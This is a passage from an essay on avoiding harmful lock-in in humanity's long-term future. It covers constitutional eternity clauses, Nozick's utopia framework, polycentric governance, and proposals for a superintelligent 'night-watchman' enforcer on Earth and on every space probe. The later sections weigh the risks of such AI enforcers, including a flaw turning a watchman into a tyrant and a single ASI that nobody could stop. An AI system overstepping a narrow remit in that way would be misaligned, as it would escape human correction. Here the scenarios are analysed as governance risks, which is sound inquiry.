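He has other reasons to refuse the first route. His definition counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so anyone who thinks a seizure of power spoils whatever follows can deny that this route leads to a near-best future. In an earlier description, quoted in *Why viatopia is important*, he wanted many moral points of view to flourish. He also told Wiblin that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral view, even after reflecting on it.

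The example therefore doesn't fairly represent what MacAskill would do, but it is a reasonable warning about what others might do with his idea. He offers viatopia as a "north star", and people who aim for a state defined by a threshold may care too much about reaching the threshold. He could avoid this by dropping it and saying that a society is better placed the higher its expected value.

The example also depends on a generous figure for liberalism. If the liberal route were worth only 5 to 10 per cent, which is what MacAskill expects of the future if humanity survives, seizing power would be at least as good. Goldstein and Salib also judge institutions by their expected value, so they would have no obvious reason to object. But the example makes an equally generous assumption about the people seizing power, which is that their morals are good. If only one such group in ten had good enough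 values, and the rest produced nothing worthwhile, seizing power would be worth 1 per cent.

### Is it enough for people to get what they want?

Goldstein and Salib mostly measure welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied, as do the economic theorems they rely on, though they acknowledge rival theories. This measure works tolerably well today because people's preferences are usually hard to change, but digital minds' preferences might be easy to change. Suppose a company creates a million minds that want only to sort invoices, and then gives them invoices to sort. Each mind has all it wants, so by this measure the company has done a great deal of good. Forethought's essay warns that people might also redesign their own wishes, and their children's, until they were delighted with "tragically mediocre" lives. A society's measured welfare could then keep rising while its members'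 lives got emptier.

Choices are also weak evidence of what people value. Joe Edelman observes in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325* that shoppers and voters usually pick from only a few options. A woman who buys one toothpaste instead of another, or votes for one of two candidates, has not shown what she would choose if offered something better.

Satisfying preferences is therefore not an adequate measure of how good a future is. It is more useful for deciding who should have the final say. People should be free to refuse a life they do not want, even if someone wiser has picked it for them, and markets and democracy give them some power to do so. Goldstein and Salib can defend markets and democracy for giving people this power and helping them correct mistakes, without claiming that a society that satisfies its members has missed nothing important.

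They would then have less reason to disagree with Carlsmith, who thinks a good future needs at least some people with power who care about what is good. Markets can work well among selfish people, but markets serve people with money, as elections serve people with votes. The captives on British slave ships had neither, and Parliament banned the slave trade partly because other people cared what happened to them.

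## Which rules would have to stay fixed?

After Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, any later Parliament could have brought it back with an ordinary vote. Most people would prefer a ban that nobody could overturn. But such a ban is a form of lock-in, and dynamists want later generations to be able to correct earlier mistakes.

Dynamists cannot avoid the problem by leaving every rule open to change. If a majority may abolish elections, or a community may forbid its members to leave, people can use their freedom to end it, and their grandchildren may be unable to undo the choice. Postrel's five rules don't solve this, because a framework that changes slowly can still become a different one. An open future therefore seems to need at least a few permanent rules.

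People may fix the wrong rules. In March 1861, after seven southern states had left the United States, Congress tried to win them back by proposing a constitutional amendment. It would have forbidden any later amendment that let Congress interfere with slavery inside a state. Several states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless. If enough states had ratified it, slaveholders could have argued that the 1865 amendment abolishing slavery was unlawful.

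### The clauses Germany cannot amend

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, was meant to make only a few things permanent, and it was written with the end of the previous constitution in mind. The previous constitution let a two-thirds majority in parliament change almost anything, and in March 1933 parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws on its own, even laws that broke the constitution. The Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. Within four months the Nazi party was the only legal one.

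Two-thirds of each house of parliament can amend most of Germany's Basic Law, and have done so dozens of times. But Article 79 makes some amendments "inadmissible", in the English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. These are amendments that would affect the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. *Inviolable*, from Tatsachen über Deutschland, a guide to the country for foreign readers, calls this guarantee a lesson from National Socialism.

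These clauses leave a great deal open. Germany must have states, but the states can change, and three of them merged in 1952 to form Baden-Württemberg. Parliament can also add to the constitution without making the addition permanent. In 2002 it made animal protection a constitutional aim, which a later two-thirds majority could remove.

Article 79 does not list itself among the things parliament may not change. Most German constitutional lawyers still reject the idea that a two-thirds majority could delete the ban and then abolish democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009) that the "eternity guarantee" prevents parliament from changing the protected principles, even by constitutional amendment.

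The German people may have more freedom than their parliament to change the constitution. The Court said that Germany could join a European federal state only by creating a new constitution. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses on the day a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. The Court did not decide whether a new constitution would also have to respect dignity, freedom and equality.

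Nobody knows how well the clauses would survive a serious attack, since no party hostile to democracy has come near a two-thirds majority since 1949. The Court has no soldiers, so the clauses would fail if officials ignored it. This weakness is also a safeguard, because people could stop obeying a fixed clause if they came to think it was monstrous.

### Many utopias under one framework

The German clauses protect one democracy, whereas Robert Nozick wanted fixed rules that would allow many kinds of society to exist side by side. The last part of his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from the fact that people differ. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains that no two people would most like to live in exactly the same world, so no single society can be everybody's utopia.

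Nozick's answer was a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, and anyone may leave one for another that will admit them. A community may hold all its property in common, ban television or require prayer five times a day. Nozick thought no state should impose such rules, but people could accept them by joining.

Nozick contrasted two ways of finding a good society. One is to work out the best society in advance and then build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes his description of cavemen sitting down together to design the best possible society for all time. Nozick asked whether our reasons for smiling at them might also apply to us.

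A filter, by contrast, starts with many attempts and removes the bad ones. Suppose fifty groups found communities. In one, the founder spends the members' savings on himself, and people leave until it closes. Another shares childcare so well that families queue to join and neighbouring communities copy it. Nobody had to know beforehand which would succeed. The founders can still plan their own communities in detail, as Disney planned his park.

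Nozick thought there had already been a test of this kind in Israel. In 1978 he noted that about 6 per cent of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz when both socialist life there and life outside were reasonably attractive. He suspected that some socialists were tempted to impose their ideal on everyone because they sensed that too few would volunteer. The figure does reflect a choice that people really had, but it is weaker evidence than he supposed, since someone who grew up in Tel Aviv may never have seriously considered a kibbutz.

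The framework has to exclude what Nozick called imperialistic utopians, who would force everybody into one pattern, and he accepted that this would leave them unsatisfied. A conquest shows only who was stronger, and it ends the loser's experiment however well it was going. That is a reason to reject the argument that a filter would reveal more if communities could fight, since people would learn which ones could defend themselves.

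Somebody must therefore stop communities from conquering one another or holding their members captive. Nozick described the framework as equivalent to his minimal state, which only protects people against violence, theft and fraud. He also said the framework might have no central authority, which is hard to believe if one community grows stronger than its neighbours. People can leave every institution in his utopia except the state that protects their right to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this state has no competitors to keep it in check, and that Nozick does not describe any constitutional limits on it.

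### How free is the exit?

Children do not choose the community they are born into. Nozick accepted that someone would have to make sure they learned about the alternatives, but their parents may have founded the community to keep those alternatives away. When the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, Justice William Douglas partly dissented because only one of the children had given her own view in court. He thought an Amish child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

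Adults who leave a community may have to leave with nothing. The Hutterites, a Christian group, hold all their property in common. In the 1960s a Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had joined another church. They had worked for the colony all their adult lives and asked for a share of what it owned, but in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to none of it.

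A central body could make leaving much easier by requiring every community to teach its children about the outside world and to give anyone who leaves a year's income. But a body that inspects schools and divides up property is no longer minimal, and a community founded to share everything might reasonably object that it cannot live as it wants. The right to leave is also of little use to someone whom no other community will accept.

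Communities can also dominate their neighbours without attacking them. A rich community might buy all the land around a poor one, until the poor one could trade only on the rich one's terms. Nozick's theory of property requires owners to compensate anyone whom their acquisitions leave worse off. But he apparently meant worse off than if nobody had owned anything, so a community could lose most of its independence without being owed any compensation.

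### Authorities that check one another

Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent used the word "polycentric" for arrangements in which no single body guards the framework. Many authorities make decisions independently, and their powers overlap, so each can check some of the others. For example, the fishers Elinor studied in Alanya enforced their own rota, but they also left a copy with the mayor and the local police.

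Polycentric government can work well even when it looks messy. In the 1960s, American reformers wanted to merge the dozens of small governments around each large city. Ostrom's team compared small independent police departments near Indianapolis with the large city force that served similar neighbourhoods next door. The small departments cost about the same, and the people they served reported quicker responses and less crime. Later studies found that crime laboratories and training worked well on a larger scale, so the best size depended on the job.

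In Nozick's framework, a person can turn to the central body if her community mistreats her, but she has nobody to turn to if the central body does. Under a polycentric arrangement, either may protect her from the other. Federal soldiers protected the black pupils in Little Rock from a state governor. In the 1850s, several northern states passed laws to obstruct federal officers who came to recapture people who had escaped from slavery.

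The drawback of overlapping authorities is that none of them can settle a dispute for good, so disputes can last for decades, as the American one over slavery did. Overlapping authorities also work best on harms that leave time for someone to notice and object. Suppose that three authorities each have an independent 90 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous laboratory, and that any of them may close it. On average, all three will miss only one dangerous laboratory in a thousand. That miss rate would be excellent for bad medicines. But if a thousand laboratories could each start a plague that killed everyone, there would be a 63 per cent chance that all three authorities missed at least one of them.

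### A night watchman for the Earth

Some writers would give an AI the job of stopping such disasters. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, proposes that leading powers such as the United States and China build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace. The name comes from "night-watchman state", another term for Nozick's minimal state. The proposal assumes that people have already learned to build AI systems they can trust.

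The ASI would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn it that the attack could not succeed. If Russia attacked anyway, the ASI would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. The ASI would also inspect or block any other superintelligence that might rival it, and stop countries from claiming parts of space too early. In the essay's example of an early claim, England in 1700 hands over its parts of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way except the Earth, at a time when nobody could have known what they were giving away.

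The author means this arrangement to be temporary, much as MacAskill means viatopia to be an intermediate state. The major powers could change the ASI's duties or retire it by consensus. The rules should not name the United States or China, because those countries may not matter much in a hundred years.

The ASI's proposed role is wider than its name suggests, since it would also prevent extortion, such as the United States threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. An enforcer that decides which drawings count as threats has some power over what people may say. Even "keeping the peace" is hard to define. One reader asked what the ASI should do if China sent police officers to arrest people in Taiwan, or if a persecuted region tried to secede.

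The essay allows that the powers might have to exempt Taiwan from protection to get China to agree. It argues that such compromises are possible because the American states reached one in their Constitution, even over the slave trade. But that compromise protected the slave trade from any amendment until 1808, and the captives had no say in it. People in any country too weak to count as a major power could likewise be harmed by a deal they had no say in. Requiring consensus would also let a single power that liked the existing borders keep the ASI in place forever.

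The essay suggests that if America and China could not trust a single system, a Chinese ASI could oversee America and its allies while an American ASI oversaw everyone else. A reader preferred separate jurisdictions, so that people could move to the one whose overseer they preferred. These versions are closer to Ostrom's arrangement and easier to escape, but if the two systems disagreed over Taiwan, no higher authority could prevent a war.

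### A watchman on every probe

Authorities can check one another only if they are close enough to find out what the others are doing and respond in time. Authorities at different stars would be too far apart to do this. In a supplement on space, the AI Futures Project suggested that every probe sent to another star might carry its own watchman. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) works out what this would involve.

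Forethought considers a future in which settlements can easily defend themselves, so most could govern themselves in peace. One settlement could still do enormous damage. It could race to seize unclaimed resources and burn many of them in the process, which would favour locust values. It could set off vacuum decay or another disaster that spreads to everyone else. Or it could create suffering on a vast scale within its own borders. Even if each settlement is very unlikely to do any of these things, the risk could be large across a great many settlements. If a billion settlements each had an independent one in 200 million chance of causing vacuum decay, the chance that none would cause it would be less than 1 per cent.

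On Earth the police can arrest a thief after the theft, but punishing offenders afterwards may not work on a cosmic scale. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to hear about it and prepare a response, and each would rather leave the fighting to others. If someone triggered vacuum decay, nobody would be left to punish them.

Distance also makes promises hard to enforce. Forethought imagines a bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will use some of his resources to create the blissful experiences that Andy values, and Andy will run digital copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep up his side of the bargain for about two million years before he can find out, and stopping then will not recover the resources he has used.

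The watchman would therefore have to prevent violations on the spot. It would stay more powerful than anyone else in its star system, monitor the building of heavy industry and new superintelligences, and let no probe leave without a copy of the watchman on board. People could ask it to enforce contracts with other systems, and it might also collect taxes for shared projects such as scientific research. Otherwise it should let people govern themselves.

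### Who could change the code?

Forethought suggests that if everybody voted for a new prohibition, every watchman would adopt it. If someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, all the watchmen would be told so that they could guard against it.

But the distances that make punishment too slow would also slow every correction to the rules. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so votes from its edge would take about 50,000 years to reach the centre, and the result would take as long to travel back. Until then, the watchmen would keep enforcing the old rule, even if everyone already thought it was a mistake. They could not let each settlement change its own code, because a settlement that wanted to do something terrible would vote to allow it.

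Forethought acknowledges that the scheme is a lock-in. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people evade it. Forethought would settle the final version only after careful reflection, and thinks the scheme may involve close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent a catastrophe.

It also admits that a single flaw could affect every settlement if all the watchmen were identical. Using several designs would reduce that risk, but it would also make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every watchman has it. With twenty independent designs, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one is flawed, but hardly any chance that all of them are. Twenty designs are safer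 if the flaw turns a watchman into a tyrant, because most settlements will escape, but one design is safer if the flaw lets someone set off vacuum decay, because a single failure would ruin everybody.

The watchmen would need to watch a great deal, perhaps every large industrial site in every star system, and Forethought accepts that some people would find this incompatible with freedom or privacy. Preventing suffering could require the closest inspection. Forethought notes that from space, a computer running blissful minds would probably look much like one running copies of Earl. A watchman looking for suffering would have to examine what the computers were doing and judge which minds were suffering, a question on which philosophers still disagree.

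Protecting property would not be neutral either. *AI 2040*, the plan behind the supplement, imagines some people buying up other people's galaxies. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that permanent property rights in space would preserve the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI and create a permanent underclass, though one that would be rich by today's standards. A watchman that punished only theft would protect that distribution for as long as the watchman existed.

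Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Most people who will ever live might be born after that. A disaster could then destroy only one group of galaxies, but nobody would be left to stop a cruel civilisation from tormenting its own members.

Forethought supports the watchman only with strong guarantees that it would enforce just the narrow code, and otherwise "would probably oppose it". It says that no government should have such power today, because a system for finding terrorists can also find dissidents, but it expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely limited tasks. Such guarantees are easier to imagine for a ban on launching probes than for a ban on causing suffering. Engineers might prove that a program follows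 its definition of suffering, but they could not prove in the same way that the definition was right.

### Which scheme leaves the most open?

| Scheme | What stays fixed | Who enforces it | How people can amend it | If the enforcer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **German clauses** | Human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the existence of states | A constitutional court | Parliament cannot, but a new constitution might | Officials and voters can refuse to obey |
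| **Nozick's framework** | Freedom to leave, and no conquest | Probably a central body | Nozick leaves this open | People have no other body to turn to |
| **Polycentric governance** | Very little | Many overlapping authorities | Each authority changes its own rules | Another authority may correct it |
| **Night-watchman ASI** | No invasions, mass killing or rival superintelligence | One ASI, or two watching each other | The major powers must all agree | With one ASI, nobody is strong enough to stop it |
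| **Watchman on every probe** | No seizing others' resources, destroying the universe or causing vast suffering | An ASI in every star system | A legitimate authority sends out an update | A shared flaw affects every settlement |

Polycentric governance preserves dynamism best because people can correct the enforcers as well as everyone else. A few unamendable clauses like Germany's would strengthen it if they protect people's ability to change other rules, as free elections and the right to leave do. The drawback is that some people will suffer under bad local authorities for longer than they would under a good central one, and there will be some dangers that nobody stops.

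This harm is worth accepting when people can recover from it, but not when one failure could kill everybody. Then an enforcer with a narrow remit may be the only thing that works. It would threaten dynamism least if it watched only for acts that could destroy other societies, and left people to decide on taxes, contracts and property. Its remit would be much narrower if it left out suffering as well, but the galaxy could then fill with tortured minds that nobody was able to help.

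An enforcer on Earth need not be permanent from the start. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. For example, a night-watchman ASI could be required to shut down after thirty years unless all the major powers renewed it. Any one of them could then end it, whereas under the original proposal any one of them could keep it going. But a country planning a war could also remove the enforcer by refusing to renew it.

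An expiry date would not suit a watchman on a probe, because vacuum decay would be just as deadly after the watchman switched off. The same recommendations include delaying decisions about who governs space. If Ord's estimate is right, even a very long delay would sacrifice almost nothing. As long as nobody launches early, people have plenty of time to find out whether the guarantees Forethought asks for are possible.
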